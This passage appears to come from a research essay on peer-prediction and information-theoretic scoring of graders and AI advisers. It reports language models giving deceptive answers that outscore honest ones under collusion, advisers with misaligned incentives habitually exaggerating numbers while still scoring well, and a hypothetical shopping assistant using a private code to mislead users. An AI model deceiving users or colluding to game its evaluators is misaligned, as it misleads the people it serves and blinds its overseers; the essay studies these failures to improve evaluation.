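Graders who make the same mistakes score higher than graders who are right more often but make different mistakes. Graders who report length instead of quality get the maximum score. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because length is a separate observation that is easier to agree on, not a distorted version of the grader's judgement about quality.

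Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that peer prediction can't avoid this problem when people can coordinate on features that are easy to observe. They recommend occasionally comparing a report with a trusted evaluation and otherwise paying a fixed amount. This approach gave stronger incentives than a large class of peer prediction methods while using fewer trusted evaluations. The equivalent for language models would be to carefully check a random sample of answers, which is possible only when someone is able to evaluate them.

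*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers graders who perceive quality as a number but can report only "high" or "low", so their reports omit some of what they perceive. A grader might write "high" for anything above 0.7, but this cutoff is stable only under certain conditions. Otherwise, she can earn more by changing it.

Graders can also coordinate without looking at the essays. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, gives an example with four questions. Two people who always answer high, low, high, low earn a determinant payment of 1 every time, but they would earn only 1/4 on average if they had perfect information and reported it honestly. Honesty is still a best response if each of the others applies the same rule to every question, but Kong's stronger guarantee, that honesty is best whatever the others do, fails. Giving each person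 the questions in a different random order, as Kong's method does, would break up this pattern, but it wouldn't stop people from coordinating on a feature of the question itself, such as its first letter.

Qiu and colleagues found a related failure with language models. With Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the results became mixed only when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues also tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and models from different families, to check that the method wasn't just measuring similarity to the majority. The method usually still worked, but they acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

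### An adviser with its own interests

If the evaluator knows the truth, they can score a report by comparing it with the truth instead of with another report. Shared errors and agreement about length then don't raise the score. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test models whose interests differ from the user's.

The model sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends the user a message about it. The user wants to choose an action equal to the number, but the model's payoff is highest when the action exceeds the number by a bias b. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's classic theory of such games, the model divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one contains the number. The number of intervals falls from seven at b = 0.01 to two at b = 0.12, where the model reveals only whether the number is above or below 0.26.

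The researchers sorted the true numbers into 20 bins and calculated a score by dividing the mutual information between bin and message by the entropy of the bins. A score of 0 means the messages carry no information about the bin, and 1 means they identify it completely.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
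| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages cover seven of the eight models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The eighth was excluded because it ignored the required format too often. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

The messages were usually false, even though these scores seem to show that the models were remarkably honest. The models typically added their bias to the true number, so if the number was 0.50 and the bias was 0.12, they would report 0.62. This doesn't lower the mutual information, because anyone who knows the habit can subtract 0.12.

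The researchers fitted the benchmark's decoder to recorded pairs of messages and true numbers, so it corrects for the model's habit of exaggerating. The exaggeration gains the model nothing against this decoder, but a user who believes the message would choose 0.62, exactly the number the model's payoff favours. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder is an idealised statistical reader and doesn't represent what any particular user would believe.

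A decoder can also miss information that a person would easily understand. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 how many intervals to use, it correctly stated the theoretical intervals in 80% of its messages at the lowest bias. The original decoder confused interval numbers with values and scored these messages 0.17, while a corrected decoder scored them 0.54. The researchers then added a check that doesn't use a fitted decoder. It reads the interval directly from the message and tests whether that interval contains the true number.

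A private code like the coded reporter's would make the gap between decoder and user much larger. If a shopping assistant called good products "a great choice" and bad ones "an excellent choice", a decoder fitted to enough past messages would give it the maximum score, while shoppers would think every product was good. If the decoder failed to learn the code, the assistant would get the same low score as one that knew nothing. To detect the deception, the evaluator has to fix the meaning of the messages in advance, for example by asking shoppers what they believe after reading them and comparing their answers with the truth.
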